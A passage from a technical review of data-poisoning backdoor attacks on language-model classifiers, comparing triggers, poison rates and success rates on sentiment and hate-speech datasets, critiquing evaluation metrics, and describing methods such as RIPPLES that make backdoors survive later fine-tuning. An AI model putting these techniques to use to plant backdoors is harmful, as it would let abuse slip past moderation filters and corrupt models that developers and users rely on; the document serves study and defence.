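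Lyu also tried the attacks with an addition to the training procedure that makes the model concentrate on the trigger through some of its attention heads, the components that determine how much each word draws on the others. Clean-label ASR for the rare word rose to 100% on both SST-2 and HSOL at the same poison rate, but ASR for the style attack on HSOL rose only from 39.3% to 40.3%. An attacker who only supplies data couldn't use this method, because it requires changing the training procedure.

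### Many common words in place of one rare word

BITE, the attack of Gupta and colleagues, was designed for this harder setting. It measures how closely a word is tied to the target label with a *z*-score:

*z*(*w*) = (*p*(*w*) − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *f*)

Here *f* is the number of training texts containing the word *w*, *p*(*w*) is the share of those texts in the target class, and *p*₀ is the target class's share of the whole training set. A word unrelated to the label scores near zero. BITE repeatedly picks the word whose score it can raise most through small, natural-looking edits to target-class texts. At test time, it adds as many of the chosen words as it can to a text from the other class.

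Gupta and colleagues poisoned 1% of each training set, kept all labels correct and attacked BERT. Clean accuracy is again in brackets.

| Attack | SST-2 | HateSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| None (untampered model) | – (91.3%) | – (91.4%) |
| Style | 17.0% (91.6%) | 55.3% (91.4%) |
| Syntax | 30.9% (91.7%) | 78.3% (91.4%) |
| BITE, knowing only its own texts | 32.3% (91.7%) | 63.3% (91.5%) |
| BITE, knowing the whole training set | 62.8% (91.8%) | 79.1% (91.5%) |

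On SST-2, BITE's attack success rate (ASR) is twice that of the syntax attack. Much of that advantage depends on knowing the word counts of the whole training set, which an attacker who contributes only a few dozen reviews may not have. On HateSpeech, BITE leads the syntax attack by 0.8 points, well within the spread between runs, so there is no evidence that it is stronger there.

Every attack scores higher on HateSpeech, probably because a classifier trained on so few hateful posts already misses many of them, and ASR counts those misses as successes. The *z*-score suggests that the attack should be harder there. If a word appears only in target-class texts, its score is √(*f*(1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀), which equals √*f* when the classes are equal in size but only about 0.37√*f* when 88% of posts are harmless. A word would have to appear in about seven times as many posts to be equally strong evidence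 for "clean", because one would expect a post to be clean anyway.

All three attacks succeeded more often on SST-2 when more of the training data was poisoned. At a 5% poison rate, ASR was 31.5% for style, 49.9% for syntax and 66.2% for BITE with full knowledge. BITE gained only 3.4 points when the rate rose from 1% to 5%, perhaps because some test sentences have room for only a few of its trigger words. Kirci and Gursoy later reran BITE on BERT at a 2% poison rate and got an ASR of 62.4% on SST-2 and 84.8% on HateSpeech, close to the original figures.

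### Making the poisoned examples harder to learn

*KALLIMA* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2022) weakens the words in a positive review that would otherwise make the trigger unnecessary for predicting the label. It replaces the words that matter most to a set of stand-in classifiers with near-synonyms until the classifiers' confidence in the label falls, and then adds the trigger. For example, "Campanella gets the tone just right" becomes "Campanona gets the hue just correct", which a person still reads as praise but a classifier labelled negative.

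The experiments tested four triggers on BERT: a misspelling taken from BadNL, a rare word, a fixed sentence, and back-translation, which translates the text into another language and back. Each table cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), followed by clean accuracy in brackets. Untampered models scored 92.0% on SST-2 and 84.9% on OLID.

| Trigger | SST-2, dirty-label | SST-2, plain clean-label | SST-2, Kallima | OLID, dirty-label | OLID, plain clean-label | OLID, Kallima |
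|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 87.7% (92.0%) | 54.4% (92.0%) | 82.6% (91.2%) | 91.3% (85.0%) | 81.8% (83.5%) | 90.4% (83.8%) |
| Rare word | 100% (92.1%) | 56.2% (91.7%) | 98.8% (91.6%) | 100% (84.4%) | 87.4% (84.2%) | 99.8% (84.6%) |
| Fixed sentence | 100% (91.4%) | 95.3% (91.6%) | 100% (91.2%) | 100% (84.1%) | 100% (83.7%) | 100% (83.9%) |
| Back-translation | 81.0% (91.9%) | 66.7% (91.3%) | 80.0% (91.5%) | 92.1% (83.9%) | 88.1% (82.0%) | 93.2% (82.7%) |

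On SST-2, the perturbation restored nearly all of the attack success rate (ASR) lost by using correct labels. A further test supports the explanation. When Chen and colleagues added the trigger before perturbing the text, the perturbation erased some of the triggers, and ASR for the misspelling trigger fell from 82.6% to 69.5%.

The OLID column needs more caution, partly because its poison rate differs from SST-2's. Chen and colleagues calculate the rate as a share of the target class, so their 10% for SST-2 is about 5% of the training set, and their 5% for OLID is just over 3%. They also describe ASR only as a score on a backdoored test set. If that set included inoffensive tweets, which make up 72% of OLID's test data, even a useless trigger would score around 70%, and the high scores for plain clean-label poisoning would be much weaker evidence of a working backdoor than they appear. OLID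 also has the largest accuracy loss in these experiments. Plain clean-label back-translation lowers accuracy by 2.9 points, or about 25 of the 859 test tweets.

### Words the classifier already likes

The lowest poison rates come from *Large Language Models are Good Attackers*, which introduces the EST-Bad attack. EST-Bad searches for a word that already pushes an untampered classifier towards the target label, then has ChatGPT rewrite the text to include it. One scathing sentence about a horror film became "Beautifully lame, even among the ranks of lame horror flicks."

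EST-Bad reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 91.6% on SST-2 with 15 altered and relabelled sentences, 0.22% of the training set. At 0.3%, its ASR was 93.5%, compared with 52.8% for an arbitrary rare word, 27.3% for style and 25.5% for a plain ChatGPT rewrite. When the poisoned sentences kept their correct labels and made up 3% of the training set, the ASR was 94.2% for EST-Bad, 77.1% for the rare word, 37.2% for style and 27.1% for the ChatGPT rewrite. Across all the attacks, clean accuracy stayed between 90.0% and 91.3% on SST-2 and between 95.0% and 95.5% on HSOL.

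EST-Bad's search favours words that already influence a clean model, so some of its success would occur without any poisoned data. "Beautifully", for example, is praise, and a sentiment classifier should treat it as positive. The attack does need little poisoned data, but that data only strengthens an effect the word already has.

On HSOL, EST-Bad reached 100% attack success with changed labels, as did an older version that inserts the chosen word without rewriting. Both attacks that use ChatGPT's writing as the trigger scored above 90% whether or not the labels were changed, including the plain rewrite that managed only about 26% on SST-2. The paper attributes this to ChatGPT's tendency to remove offensive terms when it rewrites a tweet, so these scores partly reflect that removal rather than the backdoor. The same doubt applies to EST-Bad, which also rewrites the tweets, but not to the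 older version, which leaves the offensive words in place.

### Choosing which examples to poison

Most experiments pick the examples to poison at random. Kirci and Gursoy asked whether a clean-label attack works better when the attacker selects them deliberately. They trained a stand-in classifier and selected the target-class texts to which it assigned the lowest probability of belonging to that class. The words in these texts are weak evidence for the label, so learning the trigger reduces the victim model's training loss more.

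These are their results for BERT at a 2% poison rate, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Trigger | SST-2, random | SST-2, chosen | HateSpeech, random | HateSpeech, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 93.1% (90.3%) | 99.5% (91.3%) | 96.4% (89.1%) | 96.9% (89.3%) |
| Fixed sentence | 76.3% (90.2%) | 74.0% (92.3%) | 0% (86.0%) | 100% (88.7%) |
| Syntax | 36.3% (91.4%) | 55.3% (89.5%) | Doubtful | 36.3% (88.8%) |
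| Style | 28.0% (90.3%) | 30.7% (90.2%) | 0% (86.0%) | 21.0% (86.2%) |

The entry marked doubtful repeats the SST-2 figures for both ASR and accuracy. The results for another model, RoBERTa, contain the same repetition, so it is probably a copying error.

The jump in ASR from 0% to 100% on HateSpeech may overstate the benefit of choosing better examples, because the runs with 0% may have failed to train at all. An ASR of zero with an accuracy of exactly 86.0% recurs in the HateSpeech results, especially for RoBERTa. A classifier that had learned nothing and called every post clean would have about that accuracy if 14% of the test posts were hateful.

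A classifier that labels every post as not hateful can have an attack success rate of zero only if the target label was "hateful". Kirci and Gursoy illustrate the attack with "no hate speech" as the target, but their scores fit an attacker who wants harmless posts flagged. If so, their HateSpeech results provide little evidence about getting abuse past a filter.

Across 48 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, choosing the least likely texts instead of random ones raised average ASR from 42.2% to 67.7%. In six of the combinations, random selection gave an ASR of zero and the same accuracy as a classifier that always predicts one label. Those six account for a third of the average gain. The gain is still about 20 points without them, so the method seems to work, but it depends on a suitable stand-in model. With the fixed sentence as the trigger on IMDB, ASR against RoBERTa was 90.3%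 for examples chosen with a BERT stand-in and 5.0% for examples chosen with an LSTM.

The best examples to poison also depend on whether the attacker changes their labels. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* found that a dirty-label attack on SST-2 works best with texts that the trigger changes least, measured by a clean model's internal representation. The poisoned text is then almost identical to one with the opposite label, so only the trigger can explain the difference in label. Clean-label attacks worked better with texts that the trigger changes most.

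### The same trigger in four studies

Within one study, more poison nearly always means a higher ASR, but this pattern disappears when results from different studies are compared, even for the simplest attack. All four rows below are for attacks on BERT that use a rare-word trigger and poisoned SST-2 examples with correct labels.

| Study | Share of training set poisoned | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
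| Lyu | 1% | 21.8% | 90.1% |
| Kirci and Gursoy | 2% | 93.1% | 90.3% |
| *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* | 3% | 77.1% | 91.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | About 5% | 56.2% | 91.7% |

Across these studies, ASR falls as the poison rate rises from 2% upwards, but more poison can't plausibly be the reason. The studies also differ in how they choose trigger words and how long they train. Kirci and Gursoy made two passes over the data, Chen and colleagues made three, and *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* made ten. None of these experiments shows which difference matters. A claim like "a rare word needs 2% poison" is therefore reliable only for the setup that produced it, and comparing a new attack with old ones requires rerunning the old ones under the same conditions.

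### BERT's relatives and newer models

Lyu's August 2025 dissertation tests ten attacks on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Five of them change the model's weights, so the relevant ones here are the four data-poisoning triggers already described.

At 1% dirty-label poison on SST-2, the rare word and the fixed sentence had attack success rates of at least 99.3% on every model. With correct labels, the rare word's rate fell to between 16.6% and 21.8%. The other results varied more between models. The dirty-label style attack reached 92.6% on RoBERTa but about 60% on the other two, and the fixed sentence with correct labels ranged from 27.2% on RoBERTa to 70.2% on DistilBERT. On HSOL, with correct labels, the fixed sentence reached 10% to 12% on all three models, the rare word 12% to 33%, style 31% to 42% and syntax 54% to 69%. Clean accuracy for these attacks was 89% to 95% on SST-2 and 94% to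 96% on HSOL.

The gap between dirty-label and clean-label attacks holds across the BERT family, although the exact ASR varies. But all three models date from 2018 or 2019. Kirci and Gursoy's 2025 experiments use the same three models and an LSTM, so neither set of results, though recently published, is evidence about current models. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size they tried, which suggests that scale alone doesn't protect larger models. That finding did not concern classifiers, however, and instruction-tuned models, which get their task from a written instruction, need separate experiments.

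### Why the scores do not rank the two tasks

When two training runs differ only in the amount of poison, the poison causes any large difference in ASR, allowing for random variation between runs. This is the main strength of the design. It can show that 100 altered reviews raise ASR more than 50 do, or that a rare-word trigger is less effective when the poisoned examples have correct labels.

SST-2 and HSOL differ in more than their task. SST-2 has 6,920 training sentences and OpenBackdoor's HSOL has 5,823 tweets, so a poison rate of 10% means 692 altered texts in SST-2 and 582 in HSOL. The tweets are also shorter, so a single inserted word makes up a larger part of each. The class balances differ too, and BERT trained on clean data misclassifies 9% of SST-2 texts and 4% of HSOL texts.

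The same attack can succeed on one sentiment dataset and mostly fail on another. Kirci and Gursoy attacked BERT on IMDB and SST-2 with the same triggers, using clean-label poisoning of a random 2% of the training examples. The rare-word attack succeeded 6.5% of the time on IMDB and 93.1% on SST-2, while the style attack succeeded 81.7% of the time on IMDB and 28.0% on SST-2. Clean accuracy was 92.6% and 92.8% on IMDB, and 90.3% for both attacks on SST-2. Text length is a plausible explanation, since one odd word is easily lost among 234 others in an IMDB review, while a biblical style runs through the whole review. The 2% also amounted to 450 poisoned texts for IMDB but only 138 for SST-2. Both datasets contain film reviews with the same two labels, yet the gaps between them are far larger than any gap between SST-2 and HSOL in the OpenBackdoor table.

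The comparison would be fairer if the sentiment and hate speech datasets were cut to the same number of texts, with similar lengths and equal class shares, and if each run were repeated several times. However, most posts on a real platform are harmless, so a filter trained on equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts would make different mistakes from the one an attacker would face.

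## What a clean model does with the same triggered texts

Some of the texts that ASR counts as successes would have fooled the classifier without any poisoning. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, ran a control experiment to measure how much this matters. They trained one model on partly poisoned data and a second model of the same type on the untampered data, then gave both the same triggered test texts. The clean model has never learned the trigger, so when it assigns the target label, something other than a backdoor must be responsible. Its score is the clean-model floor, and the attack success rate difference (ASRD) is the gap between the two models:

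ASRD = |ASR of the poisoned model − ASR of the clean model|

In the hypothetical test set, the clean model misses 40 of the 110 hateful posts. If the trigger is a nonsense token that has no effect on the clean model, that model misses the same 40 posts when the trigger is added. The backdoored model misses 104 of the triggered posts. ASR is then 94.5%, the floor is 36.4% and ASRD is 58 points. If the 104 posts include all 40 that the clean model missed, the backdoor flipped 64 of the 70 posts it could flip, or 91%.

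The 91% comes from dividing the difference by the room that the floor leaves:

share of available flips = (poisoned ASR − floor) / (100% − floor)

This share is useful alongside ASRD because a low ASRD can mean either that the backdoor is weak or that the classifier already made so many errors without it that the backdoor could add few more.

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) instead excludes ordinary errors by calculating ASR only on texts that the backdoored model classifies correctly before the trigger is added. In the example, the backdoored model caught 50 hateful posts without the trigger. If the six it still catches with the trigger are among those 50, the ASR is 44 out of 50, or 88%. This method doesn't need a second model, but it can't separate the effect of a backdoor from the effect of rewriting a text.

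### Scores with and without poisoning

Shen and colleagues tested a rare-word trigger, the syntax attack and the style attack in four styles (the Bible, Shakespeare, poetry and song lyrics). The style rows below give the range across all four styles and three models (BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT).

| Trigger | Dataset | Model | Clean model's ASR | Poisoned model's ASR | ASRD, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
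| Rare word | SST-2 | BERT | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 |
| Rare word | OLID | BERT | 8.2% | 100% | 91.8 |
| Syntax | SST-2 | BERT | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 |
| Syntax | SST-2 | LSTM | 47.6% | 93.1% | 45.5 |
| Syntax | OLID | BERT | 3.8% | 99.2% | 95.4 |
| Syntax | OLID | LSTM | 5.3% | 98.4% | 93.0 |
| Style | SST-2 | All three | 79.3–85.3% | 90.4–97.8% | 6.2–17.8 |
| Style | HateSpeech | All three | 88.1–90.8% | 89.6–94.0% | 0.2–4.6 |

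The style differences in the table come from subtracting the individual scores, because the paper's own summary repeats the biblical row for every style.

The correction is small for rare words. It matters more for the syntax attack on SST-2, where, without any poisoning, the LSTM mislabels nearly half of the rewritten sentences and BERT mislabels a quarter. If the style results are right, poisoning adds almost nothing on HateSpeech. Shen and colleagues therefore left that dataset out when they tested a defence, arguing that an attack with an ASRD of about one point is not a backdoor attack.

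They call an ASR significantly overestimated when the clean model's score is more than a quarter of the poisoned model's. The hypothetical hate speech filter would meet that test, since the clean model's 40 is 38% of the poisoned model's 104. Yet its backdoor flips 91% of the posts available to it, so a backdoor with an inflated score isn't always weak. On SST-2, the biblical style has an ASRD of only 14.7 points against BERT, but that is 74% of the available flips. On HateSpeech, the share is 11%.

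### Where the floor comes from

Some of the floor is ordinary error. In a task with two labels, any text from outside the target class that the model misclassifies gets the target label. *WeDef* (2022) therefore estimates a clean model's ASR as 1 minus its accuracy, assuming the trigger doesn't affect the model. This rule works well on SST-2, where BERT's accuracy of about 91% implies a floor of about 9%. Shen and colleagues measured 8.9% for the rare word.

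The rule fails when one class is rare and harder to recognise. The hypothetical clean filter has an accuracy of 94%, which would suggest a floor of 6%, but its real floor is 36% because it misses so many hateful posts. The safer formula uses only the texts that the attacker starts from:

floor for a harmless trigger = 1 − recall on the class outside the target

Even a perfect defence leaves the classifier's usual mistakes, which limit how far the ASR can fall. *SEEP* (2024) therefore compares defended models with a clean model, whose ASR it treats as an approximate lower bound.

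Rewriting can add to these errors by producing text unlike anything in the training data. Shen and colleagues used perplexity to look for such text among SST-2 sentences rewritten as poetry, and classed 21.1% of the sentences as outside the normal range. A clean model may misread such a sentence simply because it is garbled or archaic, but it can also classify one correctly, so the 21.1% is not an error rate.

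Rewriting can also change the true label, as it did in the dragon review. Shen and colleagues used a program that looks for mislabelled examples, read some of the sentences it flagged, and found cases where the attacker's label was correct. One was "this is the great work of polanski", which was plain praise after the rewriting. They don't report how often this happened.

In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues, who introduced the style attack, rewrote sentences in five styles until a clean model changed its answer, with up to 50 attempts per sentence. Three people then judged 200 of the successful SST-2 rewrites, and by majority vote only 49.5% kept their original sentiment, compared with 43% for syntactic paraphrases. Because these sentences had all changed a classifier's answer, the sample probably contains more changes of meaning than an ordinary batch of rewrites. Still, about half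 of the apparent errors came from texts whose sentiment had changed, even though Qi and colleagues had chosen the rewriting program partly because it was supposed to preserve sentiment.

### Dividing one score into three parts

Cui and colleagues' attacks had a success rate of around 20% with no poisoned training data, and they recommend reporting this baseline for every attack. Their tests of defences allow a more exact comparison. In an ideal case they call "Oracle", they removed every poisoned example from the training set, trained BERT on the rest and tested it on the triggered texts. The attack success rates ranged from 12% to 32% on SST-2 and from 4% to 8% on HSOL.

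A rare word barely changes a text, so its floor is a fair estimate of ordinary error. Subtracting it from the floor of another trigger gives the part due to the added sentence or the rewriting, and the rest of the ASR is the backdoor's contribution. These are the results for 10% mixed-label poison:

| Dataset and trigger | Ordinary error | Effect of the changed text | Effect of the backdoor | Total ASR |
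|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, rare word | 12.3 | – | 87.7 | 100% |
| SST-2, fixed sentence | 12.3 | 3.1 | 84.7 | 100% |
| SST-2, syntax | 12.3 | 20.2 | 53.6 | 86.1% |
| SST-2, style | 12.3 | 16.7 | 48.3 | 77.3% |
| HSOL, rare word | 7.8 | – | 92.0 | 99.8% |
| HSOL, fixed sentence | 7.8 | 0.2 | 92.0 | 100% |
| HSOL, syntax | 7.8 | −0.1 | 90.5 | 98.2% |
| HSOL, style | 7.8 | −4.0 | 66.6 | 70.4% |

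The division is approximate because Cui and colleagues trained a separate clean model for each trigger, and two such models make slightly different mistakes. The three points for the fixed-sentence trigger on SST-2 amount to 28 of 912 sentences. The larger effects are less likely to be due to chance.

Subtracting the floor changes the comparison between the two datasets. The style attack's total score is seven points lower on HSOL than on SST-2, but its backdoor contributes 18 points more on HSOL. The syntax attack scores 12 points higher on HSOL than on SST-2 before the subtraction and 37 points higher after it. The clean model gave the target label to paraphrased tweets no more often than to tweets containing a rare-word trigger. This makes it less likely that the syntax attack scores high on HSOL mainly because the paraphrasing program destroys the insults, since the clean model should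 then have given many of those tweets the target label too.

The same floors cast doubt on some of the clean-label results. With 1% of SST-2 poisoned, Yan, Gupta and Ren, who devised BITE, reported an ASR of 30.9% for the syntax attack and 17.0% for the style attack. Cui and colleagues' clean models scored 32.5% and 29.0% with these triggers. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different trained models and possibly different rewrites, but it gives no reason to think either attack planted a working backdoor. It also reveals a flaw in ASRD. The formula takes an absolute value, so a poisoned model that scores 12 points below the floor gets the same ASRD as one that scores 12 points above it. Keeping the minus sign would avoid this.

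### Why the style floors are doubtful

Shen and colleagues' floors for the rare word and syntax triggers on SST-2 are within about seven points of those Cui and colleagues report in OpenBackdoor. The floors for style triggers differ much more. For the biblical style on SST-2, Shen and colleagues report 80% on a clean BERT, while Cui and colleagues report 29%.

Poisoned models provide another check on the floor, the rate at which a clean model gives triggered texts the target label. Poisoning should raise that rate or at worst leave it unchanged, so an attack's ASR is a rough upper limit on its floor. Yan, Gupta and Ren measured an ASR of 17.0% for the style attack on SST-2, which is hard to reconcile with a floor of 80%. On HateSpeech they measured 55.3%, while Shen and colleagues' clean BERT had a floor of 89% to 91%.

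The target label is also unclear. Shen and colleagues don't name theirs, but they kept the settings of the original attacks. Qi and colleagues use "clean" as the target label for HateSpeech and define ASR over texts from outside the target class, so it should cover only hateful posts. Their percentages suggest that it covers harmless posts instead. An ASR is the number of successful posts divided by the total, and all 18 HateSpeech scores they report, with and without a defence, correspond to whole numbers of posts out of 1,790. If about one in nine of the 1,999 test posts is hateful, 1,790 is about the size of the harmless class and far larger than the hateful one.

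It therefore looks as if the attack made the classifier label harmless posts "hateful". One of the defended scores supports this, as ASR fell to between 7% and 8% after a defence removed the rare trigger words. If the test used harmless posts, "clean" can't have been the target label, because a working classifier would give that label to far more than 8% of them. A false alarm rate of 7% to 8% is unremarkable.

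On this reading, Shen and colleagues' floor would mean that clean models call nine in ten harmless posts hateful once a program has rewritten them in the style of the Bible or a song. Qi and colleagues' other experiment makes that very unlikely, since as many as 50 rewrites in five styles fooled a clean BERT on only 51% of HateSpeech posts. Kirci and Gursoy found an ASR of about zero for the style attack on HateSpeech when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, which also leaves no room for a high floor. (Some of their runs on this dataset may have failed to train, so their result carries less weight.)

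Class imbalance may explain the HateSpeech figures. If the triggered test set contained posts of both classes and the target was "clean", a model that ignored style would score close to 90%, because close to 90% of the posts are clean. This wouldn't explain a floor of 80% on SST-2, where the classes are about equal. The two columns may also come from different test sets. The poisoned scores for the biblical style match those published by Qi and colleagues to the second decimal place on every model, so Shen and colleagues may have copied them and run only the clean models themselves.

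Their control experiment is sound, and so are the results for rare words and syntax. But the claim that style attacks succeed mostly without a backdoor doesn't hold up. By Cui and colleagues' figures, the backdoor accounts for 48 of the style attack's 77 points of attack success on SST-2 and nearly all of its score on HSOL.

### Dataset, task and target label

Two hate speech datasets can apparently have different floors, which suggests that the task alone doesn't determine the floor. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) poisoned FLAN-T5, a language model trained to follow written instructions. They didn't report ASR for a clean model, but several of their triggers hardly worked, and those scores are close to a floor. On SST-2, a rare word in the review scored 5.1%, the token "cf" in the instruction 6.1% and a synonym in the instruction 7.6%. On HateSpeech, the same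 three triggers scored 35.9%, 35.4% and 35.0%. Three different triggers are unlikely to have equally strong backdoors, so a floor of about 35% is the more likely explanation.

HateSpeech's floor is several times higher than HSOL's 4% to 8%, although both datasets concern abusive posts. HSOL's floor is closer to that of SST-2 with a rare-word trigger. The dataset seems to matter more than the task, though the models also differ, with BERT used for HSOL and FLAN-T5 for HateSpeech.

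The choice of target label may matter as much as the dataset. Xu and colleagues' HateSpeech scores, averaged over three runs, are consistent with 256 posts, a plausible number of hateful posts in a test set of about 2,000. Their classifier was right 92% of the time, so it made about 158 errors. A floor of 35.9% means that about 92 of these were missed hateful posts, which would leave about 66 false alarms among roughly 1,744 harmless posts. An attacker who wanted harmless posts labelled hateful would therefore face a floor of about 4% with the same data and classifier.

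This may also explain OLID's low floors. Three of Shen and colleagues' OLID scores (8.24%, 98.38% and 99.19%) match whole numbers of tweets out of the 619 inoffensive tweets in the test set, but none matches a whole number out of the 240 offensive ones. If the attack in fact made inoffensive tweets look offensive, a floor of 4% to 8% is a false alarm rate and doesn't show how many offensive tweets a clean model would miss.

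A difference in floors can reverse a comparison between tasks. Against FLAN-T5, BITE scored 71.0% on HateSpeech and 53.8% on SST-2, so HateSpeech appears more vulnerable. Subtracting the rare-word scores, as estimates of the floor, leaves 35 points for HateSpeech and 49 for SST-2, which makes SST-2 appear more vulnerable. As shares of the flips possible above the floor, the results are nearly equal, at 55% for HateSpeech and 51% for SST-2.

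### Friendly words and praise

The tasks also differ in a way that doesn't depend on class balance. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) point out in *All You Need is "Love"* that the classes in hate speech detection are asymmetrical. Adding hateful material to an ordinary post makes it hateful, but adding friendly or unrelated material to a hateful post generally doesn't make it harmless.

Classifiers weigh all the words in a text, so enough harmless words can outweigh the hateful ones. Gröndahl and colleagues tested seven untampered hate speech classifiers by adding 10 to 50 unrelated words to the end of each hateful test post. With common English words, one LSTM's F1 score on the hateful class fell from 0.70 to 0.27. With words typical of the harmless posts in its training data, the score fell to 0.15. The scores of two classifiers that process characters instead of words fell from 0.75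 to about 0.5.

Only one of the seven models was largely unaffected. It was trained on the original three-class HSOL dataset, in which most tweets are offensive but not hateful. Common words are not evidence of offensiveness, so adding them to hateful posts didn't push those posts into the offensive class. The other six models regained most of their lost performance when they were trained on posts with such words added.

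All seven classifiers are older than BERT, and the additions were much longer than a typical trigger. Cui and colleagues' fixed sentence raised BERT's floor on HSOL by only 0.2 points. But the experiment with the seven classifiers shows that much of an attack's success on hate speech can come from the content of the added text, which can cause a classifier with no backdoor to make errors.

A clean sentiment classifier that changes its answer when a trigger is added may be right to do so. If an attacker adds "I love this movie" to a lukewarm complaint, the review as a whole may no longer be negative. Cui and colleagues use this sentence as an example of a trigger that could change a clean model's answer and also defeat the attacker's purpose of publishing a negative review. A clean model's high error rate on texts with such a trigger would partly reflect test labels that no longer fit the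 altered texts.

The asymmetry applies to text that an attacker adds around a hateful statement, but not to syntax and style attacks, which can delete the hateful part. Even added words can sometimes change whether the text is hateful, for example by condemning an insult that the sentence quotes. People therefore need to judge the triggered texts for both tasks, though they can probably judge a slur with a stray "cf" beside it faster than a review that contains both complaint and praise.

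### Whether the cause of an error matters

Someone who posts abuse may not care why the filter let it through. To that person, 104 of the 110 hateful posts stayed up, and subtracting 40 of them understates the attack. Shen and colleagues partly agree. They say an attack that combines a backdoor with misleading rewriting may well be stronger than either alone, but that researchers should then compare it with other methods of fooling a clean model, which need no access to the training data.

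The total is the right number for estimating how much abuse reaches readers, as long as the posts are still abusive. If rewriting has removed the insult, the post gets past the filter but no longer carries the attacker's message, so the total overstates the attack.

A clean model would also have left up 40 of the 104 posts, so the attacker gained 64. Someone deciding whether poisoning is worth the effort needs that second number. The platform's owner needs both, because the two groups of posts have different remedies. Removing the poisoned examples and retraining would catch the 64, while catching the other 40 would take a better classifier.

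## Experiments that move a poisoned model to another dataset

Removing poisoned examples and retraining works only for someone who has the poisoned data. A developer who downloads a classifier has only the weights, and usually trains them further on their own texts. If those texts are clean, this training may remove a backdoor even if the developer doesn't know it is there. Researchers say that a backdoor "transfers" when it survives the move to a new dataset, but they use the word for three different things.

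A user may train a poisoned model on another dataset for the same task, as when an attacker poisons a sentiment model on IMDB and the user fine-tunes it on SST-2. The user may also train it for a task the attacker didn't target, such as sorting news stories. Transfer to another architecture involves poisoned texts instead of poisoned weights. The attacker prepares the texts with one type of model, and the victim trains a different type on them. Kirci and Gursoy found that this works between BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Chen and colleagues used several models at once to create Kallima's perturbed reviews, because a text that is hard for one model to classify may not be hard for another. The experiments below concern weights, so they involve only transfer to another dataset or task.

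### Why clean tuning can erase a backdoor

Clean texts contain no triggers, so nothing in them directly teaches the model to ignore one. The backdoor suffers because it shares weights with ordinary classification, and tuning changes those weights. Kurita and colleagues describe the effect of a single training step. Let θ be the model's weights. Let *L*(P) be the poisoning loss, which is low when triggered texts get the target label, and *L*(FT) the user's loss on clean texts. A step with learning rate η changes the poisoning loss by approximately

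−η ∇*L*(P) · ∇*L*(FT)

where ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in the space of weights along which a loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point roughly the same way, their product is positive, and a step that improves clean classification also strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposing directions, the same step weakens it. The approximation leaves out terms in η², so it becomes less reliable as the learning rate grows.

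Their first method, RIPPLe, adds a penalty during poisoning whenever the product is negative. This favours weights at which the user's later training doesn't conflict with the backdoor. An attacker who lacks the user's data estimates the user's gradient from a proxy dataset. The second method, RIPPLES, also gives the trigger word an initial internal representation similar to that of words the model already links to the target label, such as "excellent". Kurita and colleagues compared both methods with plain training on poisoned data.

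### Known data and proxy data

When the attacker poisoned BERT with SST-2 itself, all three methods had a label flip rate of 100% after clean tuning. The table shows the other cases, with clean accuracy for SST-2 and macro F1 for OLID in brackets.

| Tuned on | Poisoned with | Plain | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 14.5% (83.1%) | 99.8% (92.7%) | 100% (92.2%) |
| SST-2 | Yelp reviews | 100% (90.8%) | 100% (92.4%) | 100% (92.3%) |
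| SST-2 | Amazon reviews | 100% (91.4%) | 100% (92.2%) | 100% (92.4%) |
| OLID | OLID | 99.2% (78.3%) | 100% (79.3%) | 100% (79.3%) |
| OLID | Jigsaw toxic comments | 74.2% (81.2%) | 80.4% (79.4%) | 96.7% (80.7%) |
| OLID | Abusive tweets from another collection | 79.5% (77.3%) | 87.1% (79.7%) | 100% (80.9%) |

An untampered model scored 92.9% on SST-2 and 80.2% on OLID, with flip rates of 4.2% and 7.3%.

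The gap between 14.5% and 100% in the first row appears with only one of the three proxies, IMDB. With Yelp or Amazon reviews, plain poisoning worked every time. Plain poisoning also seems to have damaged the model poisoned through IMDB, whose clean accuracy was almost ten points below normal. That model misclassified 17% of ordinary sentences, so a flip rate of 14.5% on negative ones could occur without a backdoor.

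IMDB is not always the weak proxy. When Kurita and colleagues repeated the test on XLNet, another pre-trained model, plain poisoning reached 94.9% through IMDB and 50.5% through Yelp, while RIPPLES reached at least 99% through every proxy. Plain poisoning is better described as unreliable than as weak. Its losses were steadier on OLID, where moving from known data to a proxy lowered its attack success by 20 to 25 points and that of RIPPLES by at most 3.3.

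They also tried triggers that customers might use unprompted. In a test where the attacker knew the tuning dataset, SST-2, they tied positive sentiment to the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia. The flip rate was 100% and clean accuracy was 92%. They didn't repeat this test with a proxy dataset. The names are probably rare in film reviews, which would help the backdoor survive tuning.

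### Higher learning rates, and spam

Kurita and colleagues then fine-tuned the same poisoned models with 2.5 times the learning rate and a quarter of the batch size.

| Tuned on | Poisoned with | Plain | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 39.5% (89.5%) | 50.5% (90.2%) | 63.1% (90.7%) |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 10.3% (76.6%) | 29.6% (89.8%) | 52.8% (90.1%) |
| SST-2 | Yelp reviews | 25.5% (87.0%) | 14.3% (91.3%) | 50.0% (91.4%) |
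| SST-2 | Amazon reviews | 14.7% (82.3%) | 10.3% (90.4%) | 55.8% (91.6%) |
| OLID | OLID | 56.7% (78.3%) | 64.2% (78.9%) | 100% (78.7%) |
| OLID | Jigsaw toxic comments | 57.1% (79.9%) | 65.0% (79.6%) | 81.7% (79.2%) |
| OLID | Abusive tweets | 49.6% (79.6%) | 66.7% (80.4%) | 91.3% (79.3%) |

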